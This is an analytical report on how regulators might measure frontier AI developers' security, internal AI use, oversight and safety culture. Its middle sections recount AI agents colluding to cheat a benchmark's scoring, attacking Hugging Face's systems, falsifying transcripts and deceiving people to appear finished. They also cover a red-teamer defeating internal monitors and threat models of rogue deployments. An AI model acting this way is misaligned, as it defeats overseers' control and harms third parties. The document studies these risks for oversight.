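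Automated checks can be wrong too. Businesses that handle payment cards use scanning tools to help show that they meet the industry's security standard. When researchers tested the scanners, some did not consistently detect known flaws, and businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes got certificates. A regulator relying on automated indicators could guard against this by planting harmless known flaws in a test system and checking whether the software reports them.

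A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules for handling classified information were easier to follow because they were unambiguous, while other experts complained that such rigid rules turn security into box-ticking. Bad audit results also don't prove that a regime failed, because nobody knows how the audited hospitals and contractors would have behaved without it. The audits may even have helped by exposing gaps that the organizations could then close.

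Limited inspection capacity is the weak point of many regimes. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, and at one point the health department had only 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organizations. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could test all of them. The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues outline for AI would combine quarterly risk reports with in-person inspections and penetration tests, in which government experts try, with permission, to break into a developer's systems.

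### A halt within 35 seconds

A developer can report how well some controls perform, not just that they exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that this applies to research jobs, and that monitoring also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

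This is much more useful than a tick next to "emergency stop". An overseer can ask for a demonstration, compare the figure with another developer's, and notice if it gets worse. But the clock starts when someone gives the order. The time that matters for safety starts when something goes wrong:

total time = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

Suppose monitors take 20 minutes to notice a problem, staff take another 10 to agree on a halt, and the halt itself takes 35 seconds. The halt then accounts for about 2% of the total time. Halving it would save less than 18 seconds, so the developer would do better to work on its monitoring. An automatic stop removes most of the decision time, but only for events the monitor recognizes.

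It is also unclear from the figure what stops, since a model may already have started a program that keeps running after the model itself stops. The 35 seconds could be the slowest result in many drills or a limit engineers designed for, and it could apply to every job or only to those connected to the central system.

A standard form could settle much of this with fields for the events that start and stop the clock, the share of jobs covered, the number of drills, and the slowest result. The number of drills matters because a short run of successes proves little. If a system halted in time in all 20 drills, and the drills resembled real emergencies, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. After 100 straight successes, the limit falls to 3%. But staff who know a drill is coming can make sure the right people are at their desks, so drills would give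 the fairest measurement if someone outside the team chose when to hold them.

### A break-in through a supplier

A real attempt to break into a developer's systems can reveal weaknesses that no checklist includes, though the testers and the developer may draw different conclusions from it. For example, an uninvited security firm might get into a developer's business systems through a supplier's software and read salary records and internal messages.

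The security firm announces that the developer's security has failed. The developer replies that the intruders never reached its weights or source code, and that the firm is exaggerating. Both would benefit from their own version, since a dramatic break-in is good publicity for the firm and a minor one is better for the developer.

Both could still be right about the facts. A company can guard its weights far better than its payroll systems, and RAND's security levels encourage this by giving weights their own controls. So the intrusion would be good evidence about the business systems but weak evidence about the weights, unless the firm also tried to reach the weights and failed. The messages could still matter if any of them discussed training methods.

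A checklist would probably miss a way in through a supplier's product. SL2 already includes a review of suppliers' security, but a developer could complete that review, truthfully tick the box, and still have this weakness. Arranging simulated attacks in advance would avoid much of the dispute over them. A regulator or embedded assessor could agree with a few senior people on which systems are in scope, when testers must stop and who learns the results, without telling the staff who are supposed to notice the attack.

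### Which fields suit a form

Developers can report most security indicators on a form, as long as someone sometimes checks the answers. The case for surprise inspections is strongest where the outcome depends on how people react or on a weakness nobody has listed.

| Control | On the form | By unannounced test |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | Share of accounts covered, with a list of exceptions | Whether there is a way in through an account missing from the list |
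| Storage of weights | Number and location of known copies, and of people with access | Whether testers find another copy, or can take one out |
| Software updates | Time taken to fix serious flaws, from automated records | Whether the scanner misses a flaw that testers planted |
| Suppliers | Which suppliers have access to what, and the last review | How far testers get if they start from a supplier's access |
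| Monitoring | Which systems produce logs, and who reads them | How long staff take to notice an intruder |
| Emergency halt | Slowest result, share of jobs covered, number of drills | Time from the start of a staged problem until everything stops |

The US nuclear regulator already uses plant operators' reports to decide where to send inspectors. An AI regulator could do the same, but it should also inspect some developers at random, because otherwise a developer with flattering figures would never be tested.

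Some tests should be announced in advance. RAND's SL3 includes attacks by outsiders who have seen the design and the code, which takes weeks of cooperation. These testers will find flaws that others would miss, but their work can't show whether the night shift would notice an unexpected intruder. The results of both announced and surprise tests can go on the form: the dates, the systems in scope, how many days the testers spent, how far they got and when staff detected them. The number of flaws found is a poor way to compare developers, because better testers find more.

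Even testing gives only partial evidence of security against the strongest attackers. If a team tries to steal the weights for a month and fails, this shows only that this team could not do it in that time. RAND expects capable states to have methods that nobody has described in public, and national security experts told its researchers that most such attacks they know of never became public. For SL4 and SL5, an overseer therefore also needs specialists who can study the design and judge what would happen if an attacker got past a layer of defense in a way no tester had thought of.

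## What can be counted about AI use inside a developer, and what must be seen?

Most security controls keep outsiders away from a developer's models, but the models already work inside the company as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. They write code, run experiments, and help train and monitor other models, and some can access model weights or start training runs. If an agent with that much access sabotages its work or hides a mistake, the damage can carry over to the next model.

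An overseer that tests a model just before its public release learns little about how the developer uses it internally. By then staff may have used the model for some time, and testers usually receive it without the tools, permissions and monitors that accompany it in internal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that internal agents may have fewer guardrails than public ones. Some models never get a pre-release test because the developer doesn't plan to release them. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said that an internal research prototype it didn't intend to release drove most of the attack.

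### Fourteen possible measurements

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research, how this affects the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. They are most concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week that need careful review, and staff review 700 of them, leaving a gap of 300. A year later, agents produce 3,000 such changes a week, and staff with better tools review 2,000. Staff now review almost three times as many changes, but the gap has grown to 1,000. If a form recorded only the number of reviews, oversight would appear to have improved.

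The table groups the metrics by how feasible Chan and colleagues think they are, with one of the limits they give for each.

| Feasibility | Metric | A stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| High | AI scores on tests of research tasks | Real research is longer and more ambiguous |
| High | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage | Models increasingly recognize tests and act differently |
| High | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Answers are subjective |
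| High | Capital share of research spending | It can rise for reasons other than automation |
| Moderate to high | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | It doesn't show what caused the gain |
| Moderate to high | Number of researchers, and the spread in their performance | Headcount also follows funding and strategy |
| Moderate to high | Division of compute among uses | Companies may sort uses differently |
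| Moderate to high | AI permission lists | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Moderate | Trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Moderate | Researchers' use of time, tracked by software | Software can't see mental effort |
| Low to moderate | Share of planted subversion attempts that oversight catches | It doesn't show whether AI would try unprompted |
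| Low to moderate | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it |
| Low to moderate | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | People disagree about what a defect is |
| Low to moderate | AI subversion incidents | Attempts that nobody detects don't count |

The easier metrics mostly use records that companies already keep or tests they already run. To measure the hardest four, a company must first define a term, such as "defect" or "high-stakes decision", or build a realistic copy of its own research environment. All four concern oversight, which a regulator would most want to know about.

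Some of the ratings may be optimistic. Chan and colleagues expect frontier developers to track their compute meticulously because it costs so much. But Charnock and colleagues report that when METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined four frontier developers, it found that they varied in how thoroughly they tracked internal use. If a regulator asked every developer to break down its compute by use, some might answer with guesses.

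Most of the metrics also lag behind events, and a small change in one can hide a large real change. Suppose a project involves 100 days of work and AI does 95 of them almost instantly, leaving five days of work for people. If AI takes over those as well, the automated share rises by only five percentage points, but nearly all the remaining delay disappears. Chan and colleagues give setting research direction as an example of a step that could hold up everything else in this way.

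Chan and colleagues suggest four metrics for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute, and capital share. Two of these are in the group that is hardest to collect, so they can't have been chosen for ease of collection. All four could help a competitor or embarrass the company, so companies are unlikely to publish them. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments might receive only industry-wide totals. These could help a legislature decide whether it needs a new law, but they would be a poor guide for inspectors. If reported incidents rose from 50 to 90, inspectors couldn't tell from the total whether one company accounted for all of the increase.

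### Would three of these work on a form?

A good field on a form gets the same answer from two companies that do the same thing. An outsider can check the answer, and a company can't easily improve it without becoming safer. The answer also has to be useful to the regulator.

Capital share does well on all but the last of these tests. It is the fraction of a company's research and development spending that goes to compute, and it should rise if agents replace people. Companies already keep the accounts, tax rules define research spending, and an auditor can check the invoices. But the share can also rise when agents replace no one. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, for a share of 75%. If agents let it cut the $2 billion to $1.5 billion, the share rises to 80%. If it replaces nobody and spends another $2 billion on a big training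 run, the share also rises to 80%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest reading the figure together with the division of compute. It would be simpler for the form to ask for the dollar amounts, with compute for internal agents on its own line, and for the regulator to calculate the percentage.

A permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each needs. The regulator could choose the actions, such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, so that every developer reports on the same ones. Software could then compare much of the list with the access agents actually have. Checking whether reviewers consider requests carefully is harder. If one engineer has to approve 240 requests in an eight-hour day, each gets two minutes, yet the developer can still truthfully report that a human approves every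 request. Reporting the number of requests per reviewer and the share refused would help a little. But a low refusal rate could result from careless reviewers or good agents, and someone has to read a sample of the requests to find out which.

Of the three indicators, the number of subversion incidents works least well as a count. It covers attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating test results. Suppose agents at one developer make 100 attempts and its monitors catch 20%, while agents at another make 40 attempts and its monitors catch 80%. The first reports 20 incidents and the second reports 32, so the second looks worse despite having fewer attempts and better monitors. The first could also report zero incidents by switching its monitors off.

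A regulator could correct for this by also asking what share of planted attempts the monitors catch. Dividing 20 by 0.2 and 32 by 0.8 recovers the true figures, but only if the planted attempts resemble the real ones. The count also depends on the unit the developer chooses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites an analysis by Hugging Face that found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. About 700 agents took part. A developer could defensibly report this as one incident, 700 or 17,600.

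A record of each incident is much more useful than a count of incidents. Chan and colleagues want companies to record what the system attempted, when, in what setting, how they detected it, how severe it was and why it happened. Most of this can be entered on a form, but the reason often can't, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions can leave much the same evidence as one that meant to get around them.

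### Two figures that can't be compared

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a figure for how much AI contributes to their research. In the same post where it proposed publishing its division of compute, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August.

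The second figure, OpenAI's, measures how long agents run. It adds up the hours of all the agents, including those that other agents start, and converts them into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday. Agents therefore supplied 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76%, but this doesn't show that OpenAI has automated about three times as much of its research as Anthropic. A researcher who keeps several agents busy for a total of 24.8 hours a day could produce the same ratio of 3.1 while directing every project, with AI leading none of them. If the next model did the same tasks twice as fast, the ratio would fall to 1.55 with no loss of automation. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday.

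Anthropic's figure is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but it depends more on judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as leading a piece of work and how to weigh small tasks against large ones. If Anthropic switched to a newer model for the rating, the percentage could change even if the work stayed the same. The denominators also differ. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data cover most but not all use of coding agents.

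Even figures from a single company can seem to conflict. Citing Anthropic's August risk report, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software, and that AI had made research significantly faster but not twice as fast. In roughly the same period, Claude led about a quarter of the work. These figures can all be true, since writing code is only part of research. But a regulator that received just one of them could form a very different picture from a regulator that received another.

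The figures also lose their context as people repeat them. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, a business essay, cites the 3.1 figure in a passage about how agents give researchers more capacity. Someone who read only that passage could easily conclude that each researcher now gets three extra people's worth of work done. OpenAI's original post gives more context, reporting that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

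A common form could fix part of this. OpenAI sorted its agents' work with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. If every developer used the same scheme, a regulator could watch for agents beginning to take over decisions as well as code. The regulator would also need one outside rater, or at least one set of rating instructions, for all developers.

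Staff surveys are another common but rough measure. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered a later Anthropic risk report, recommended that the company change the framing of its internal surveys, ask more people and offer finer choices of answer. These improvements are fairly easy, and a regulator could make them once for the whole industry by writing the questions itself. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be easier to compare across companies.

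### What California receives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already requires large developers to report on internal use, but with hardly any fixed fields. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a new model internally without publishing a transparency report. The periodic summaries of internal-use risk assessments sent to the Office of Emergency Services fill some of this gap, but only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to send them.

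Catastrophic risk is defined fairly precisely as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, points out that "internal use" is not defined and suggests that it may refer to updates or modifications of a model. Charnock and colleagues take it to include testing, writing code and training other models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, so a developer that didn't regard testing as use could leave such a risk out of its summary.

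The law also doesn't say what a summary must contain. The developer's published framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, but the developer chooses the method and level of detail. One company might send a page concluding that the risk is low, while another sends 30 pages on permissions and monitoring. The ban on materially false or misleading statements makes fabrication risky, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

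Confidentiality is the best feature of the arrangement. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know their contents. California could therefore get much more information from them by attaching a short form with the permission list, the compute that internal agents used, and the record of each subversion incident. But the office would still receive only a summary of the assessment and would have to rely on the developer's account of the full version.

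### A questionnaire with access, at four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR combined fixed questions with direct testing of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked each company what its best models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. Each company also let METR test its most capable internal models and read their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. METR tied the exercise to a period instead of a product launch so that it could repeat the exercise whether or not anyone released a model.

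METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR looked for means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but couldn't make one that was hard to remove. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected both to become more plausible within months.

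METR had to ask the companies how they used and monitored their agents, but it could test the models' behavior itself. Some companies privately described incidents they hadn't published. In both METR's own tasks and the companies' reports, agents facing hard problems often deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme steps to gain lasting power.

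METR asked four companies similar questions, then tried not to invite comparisons between them, partly to protect its relationships with them. Participants could also redact private details or quietly withdraw. The public therefore couldn't see which company gave the worst answers. A regulator with legal powers wouldn't have to avoid comparisons to protect its relationships with companies.

Around the same time, a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, testing part of the software that monitors the company's internal agents for severe misbehaviour. An Anthropic employee had proposed the visit. The researcher played a misbehaving AI and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. The visit uncovered several weaknesses unknown to Anthropic, including kinds of agent activity that the monitoring missed. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without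 specific knowledge of the company's systems. A form asking whether Anthropic monitored its internal agents would not have revealed these weaknesses, because the company could truthfully have answered yes.

The weaknesses were less alarming than they sound, because nobody was monitoring the researcher's own notes. METR says that monitors that saw those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that models of the time would therefore find it very hard to fool the monitors. This reassurance depends on models having to write their reasoning where a monitor can read it, and it may not last. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. The visit was also small, with one person examining a subset of the monitors, and METR's account doesn't mention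 any test of what staff do after an alarm.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it in July 2026. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages about how to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

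A standard figure for monitoring coverage would have given little warning. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning didn't run on these tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to cover more training and testing.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, went to OpenAI's offices at the end of July for a planned two-day visit to study what the agents had done. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they told OpenAI that the data were incomplete, it invited them back twice and gave them more. By the end, they had spent six days there, obtained about 1,300 transcripts and spoken with nine OpenAI researchers. The return visits corrected some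 basic mistakes. One was that, until the third visit, the investigators thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage of the agents' project, when it was the name of an agent.

With the fuller data, they could also check how much they were still missing. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that their data included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

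Reading the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it, whereas The Decoder describes the goal as stealing the test's solutions. If the agents were only after the solutions, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding them better. METR's account points to a broader problem, that agents given impossible tasks will put a lot of effort into fooling whatever grades them.

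The investigators still couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't take it directly from the company's systems. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, which left out three things an overseer would want to know: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

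They also couldn't read most of what they received, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators. The transcripts themselves weren't fully reliable either, since agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though every case that METR found was small and easy to spot. Six days of access produced a far better account than a form could have, but much of that account relies on one AI system's reports about others.

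### What GovAI wants assessors to examine

Charnock and several of the co-authors work at GovAI, the research organization that also led the work on the 14 metrics. They want embedded assessors to start by examining how developers monitor internal agents, which security controls and permissions limit those agents, and whether models pursue the aims their developers intended (model alignment).

Monitoring has to cover an agent's activity, recognize harm and get an alarm to a reviewer in time. A developer could report a respectable-looking percentage for each step. Suppose monitors cover 95% of activity and recognize 80% of the harmful actions they see, and reviewers reach 70% of the alarms before any damage is done. Multiplying the three gives 53%, so almost half of harmful actions would get through. The true figure could be lower, because the calculation assumes that harmful actions are spread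 evenly, while an agent evading detection would concentrate them in the gaps. An assessor inside the company can send test cases through the whole live system and see how many it stops.

For security controls and permissions, assessors would check whether agents can get out of their sandboxes, the closed environments they are supposed to run in, and whether they have passwords or computing power that their tasks don't require. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. It could report the number on a form, but an assessor would have to find out why the others don't and whether the reasons are good. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has tried an embedded assessment of this kind, so its practicality is unproven.

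Alignment is the hardest area to standardize, because a finished model may no longer show what went wrong during its training. During one part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. Standard scores can also miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, a model the company studied that readily joined in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to test versions of a model from mid-training and examine its training tasks. They would also ask staff whether current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months.

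They give several reasons why remote review can't do all this. A developer would have to build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, and they couldn't easily tell whether it was accurate. The real systems change constantly, so even a good copy would soon be out of date. Some flaws appear only when two systems interact, so a reviewer who receives the systems separately won't see them. Giving outsiders deep access over the internet also gives thieves another way in, whereas a visitor can use the company's own computers in a locked room.

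These reasons are strongest for monitoring and permissions, where the weaknesses METR found at Anthropic depended on the details of a live system. They are weaker for alignment. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders could test unfinished models over an ordinary remote connection, and that in early trials developers could run the outsiders' tests themselves. Remote reviewers can also interview staff and ask for more documents. METR reached its conclusions about four companies with an evaluator inside only one of them.

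Because monitoring changes so often, Charnock and colleagues want assessors to stay permanently, with extra investigations after serious incidents. A form could make their job easier by listing every kind of agent activity the developer exempts from monitoring, with the reason for each exemption. Assessors could start with this list and spend the rest of their time looking for activity that should be on it but isn't.

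## Can safety culture and the quality of decisions be measured?

Employees can often tell an inspector things that no record contains, such as which agents go unmonitored or which test result worried people. Whether they do depends partly on safety culture, people's shared habits in dealing with risk. An overseer can measure some of this culture by surveying staff, but a good score is only weak evidence that a company is safe. A form can record who approved a launch and what evidence they had, but someone still has to judge whether they reasoned well.

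### What surveys, reports and interviews miss

Companies usually measure safety culture with an anonymous survey. Staff rate statements such as "my manager would delay a launch for safety" from 1 to 5, and the company averages the answers. Researchers call the result safety climate, meaning how employees perceive the policies, procedures and practices around safety. Surveys are cheap, and a company can ask everyone the same questions every year. But people who have taken the same shortcut for years may no longer notice it, and will sincerely give their employer a 5. Others may doubt that the survey is anonymous, which is reasonable in a team of four because answers could be traced to individuals.

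Experts also disagree about what to ask. *Safety Culture Assessment in Health Care*, a review of hospitals' tools by the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, concluded that none adequately covers all the main dimensions of safety culture, and recommended none for large-scale use in accreditation. Ellis, Falkland and colleagues add in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* that survey fatigue makes it harder to get enough responses.

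Another method is to count the incidents and concerns that staff report. As with AI subversion incidents, the count can fall because fewer problems come to light. If staff report half of 40 problems one year, then become nervous and report a quarter of 60 the next, reports drop from 20 to 15 even though the culture has got worse. Workers often don't report even injuries, which are much harder to hide than a researcher's private doubts about a model. A US government audit suggested that workers may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus.

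Interviewers can follow up. If an engineer says that anyone can raise a concern, they can ask when somebody last did and what happened next. But interviews take time, different interviewers may hear different things, and some people will admit less to an interviewer than on an anonymous survey. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes differences between questionnaire and interview results at Norway's rail administration, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. The administration then put a lot of effort into improvements, but a follow-up study suggested that these suffered from the same organisational shortcomings they were supposed to fix.

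### A good survey before a blowout

Norwegian law requires oil companies to promote a sound culture of health, safety and environmental protection, as Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *HSE and Culture* explains. In 2003, researchers surveyed workers on Snorre Alpha, a platform that the Norwegian company Statoil operated in the North Sea. On 28 November 2004, the crew lost control of a well, and a cloud of gas engulfed the platform but, by luck, didn't ignite.

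*Assessing safety culture* (Antonsen, 2009) compared the survey with two investigations of the Snorre A blowout. The survey gave no useful warning, and on some points it suggested strengths where the investigators found weaknesses. Statoil's inquiry attributed the blowout to inadequate planning, poor understanding of the risk and failure to follow the company's governing documents (Oil & Gas Journal, *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*). A later study for the company also found weaknesses in organisation and management (Statoil, *Snorre A blowout causes analysed*, 2005).

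In *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) repeated the comparison with a Dutch air force squadron they had surveyed only weeks before one of its helicopters hit a light post while taxiing in 2013. For each topic, respondents read five descriptions of a workplace in random order and chose the one closest to their own, instead of giving a rating from 1 to 5. Most answers about openness and recognizing one's own limits described a mature culture. But accident investigators found that the crew had been irritated and distracted and had done nothing about it. The co-pilot had seen the post but didn't mention it because he thought it was far enough away.

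Both studies started with an accident, which limits what they can prove. Many other platforms and squadrons may have had good scores and no accident, and nobody would have written a paper about them. Investigators who know that a rotor struck a post will look for failings, and will probably find some. One accident in one squadron can show that a high score is compatible with serious weaknesses, but it can't establish that high scores predict accidents, despite the paper's title.

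The squadron's survey did contain one warning. When asked about learning from safety reports, 39% of respondents chose the description in which nothing changes after someone writes one, making it the most common answer. The accident investigators noted that a squadron helicopter had hit a container in a similar accident three years earlier. An overseer who saw only an overall rating would have missed the warning, so a form should include the answers to each question.

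Hindsight probably doesn't explain everything the investigators found on Snorre Alpha either. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Statoil Troll Songa Endurance investigation of well control incident* reports that the faults behind a 2016 incident largely matched those the regulator had found after Snorre Alpha and after another incident in 2010. Statoil had worked on them for years. The regulator may well have identified habits that the company found very hard to change, though perhaps it looks for the same faults every time.

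### When scores did predict accidents

Studies that compare many workplaces provide better evidence for surveys. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined 11 studies that surveyed groups of workers first and counted their injuries afterwards. The correlation between survey scores and injuries was −0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that higher scores always go with fewer injuries. If scores and injuries both followed a bell curve, a workplace with an above-average score would have about a 58% chance of having fewer injuries than average, which is slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

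The correlation between survey scores and injuries seems to vary a lot between settings, with a plausible range of −0.65 to 0.18, so some surveys may predict nothing. Questions about managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries better, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range that stayed below zero. Scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Past injuries predicted later survey scores slightly better than scores predicted later injuries. A bad score after an accident may therefore mostly reflect that accident, which the overseer already knows about.

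Fires and chemical spills are a closer comparison than worker injuries for the accidents that worry AI regulators. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a company that handles hazardous chemicals. Sites where staff agreed that routine housekeeping was good had fewer small fires the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer moderate spills and releases (−0.42). Sites where staff said that colleagues corrected safety problems promptly also had fewer small fires (−0.34). Answers about whether operators could shut down equipment, or whether managers focused on process safety in audits, predicted almost nothing.

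These results warrant some caution. Of the 288 correlations the researchers calculated between survey questions and incidents before or after the survey, 15 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 14. However, all 15 pointed in the expected direction and all but one involved housekeeping or prompt correction, so chance is not a very good explanation. The worst incidents were too rare to analyse. A regulator would have the same trouble with frontier AI, where there are only a few developers and the most serious accidents may not have happened yet. Even for older industries, Steijn (2024) concludes that there is no definitive scientific answer on whether culture and safety performance are related.

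An AI regulator could still borrow the idea behind the two questions that worked. Both are about whether people look after ordinary things, some of which a developer can count without asking for opinions. It could report how many known safety problems are open, how old they are and how often managers extend the deadlines. Nobody has shown that these figures predict AI accidents, but they are less easily skewed by overly positive answers than a survey is.

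### How nuclear inspectors infer culture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also looks for signs of safety culture in inspection findings. Inspectors write up specific failings, such as a botched repair or a skipped check. For many of these, they also record the habit that contributed most, using a standard list that includes ignoring a procedure and assuming that something is safe without checking. If the same habit turns up often enough within a year, even in unrelated parts of the plant, the agency treats it as a theme and expects the operator to deal with it. If the theme persists, the agency can ask for an assessment of the plant's safety culture.

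At an AI company, inspectors might find an agent that still had access to model weights after its project ended, a monitor that nobody switched back on after maintenance, and a safety test that staff marked as complete when it was only half finished. Each could be a minor slip, but together they suggest that people close tasks without checking that they are finished. Few people would admit to this habit in a survey, and many might not know they have it.

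This method lets an agency count inspectors' judgements, but it still depends on those judgements. One inspector might attribute the unfinished test to carelessness and another to pressure from a launch date. The total also rises with the hours spent inspecting, so a company that nobody inspects will have no bad habits on record. An AI regulator would need to do a lot of inspection before it could learn much from the patterns.

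### The EU's signs of a healthy risk culture

The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice asks developers that sign it to promote a "healthy risk culture", in which people responsible for serious risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. The code gives seven examples of what such a culture might look like but doesn't set a required score. A developer could count something for each example.

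| Sign in the code | What a form could record | What an inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework | Briefings, and the share of staff who attended | Whether leaders follow the framework when it delays a product |
| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Objections, and decisions that changed after one | Which objections people kept to themselves |
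| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Who sets risk assessors' pay, and any bonuses for launch dates | Whether careful people get promoted |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Answers and response rates for each team | Why a team has low scores or doesn't answer |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Number of reports, time to reply, and changes made | Whether the changes dealt with the problem |
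| The company reminds staff each year of its whistleblower policy | Date, and the share of staff it reached | Whether staff trust the policy |
| The company doesn't retaliate against people who give authorities information about serious risks | Dismissals, demotions and lawsuits involving such people | The real reason for each one |

The annual reminder is easy to report on a standard form, but a company could send it on time every year and still have a terrible culture. As with surveys of AI use, the regulator should write the staff survey questions, since developers could otherwise choose ones that their staff will answer favourably. Counts of objections and reports have the problem described above, that a lack of complaints can be mistaken for safety. They are more informative alongside the survey results. If a team reports no concerns but a third of its members say they would be uncomfortable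 raising one, an inspector should probably talk to them.

Departures are also easy to count, although the code doesn't list them. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August 2024. Jan Leike, one of those who left, said publicly that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In that case, the number of departures and an insider's explanation both suggested a problem with safety culture. But people also leave to start companies or join competitors, and a low number the next year might only mean that the unhappy staff had already gone.

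### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not say publicly what that information was. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also says the company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

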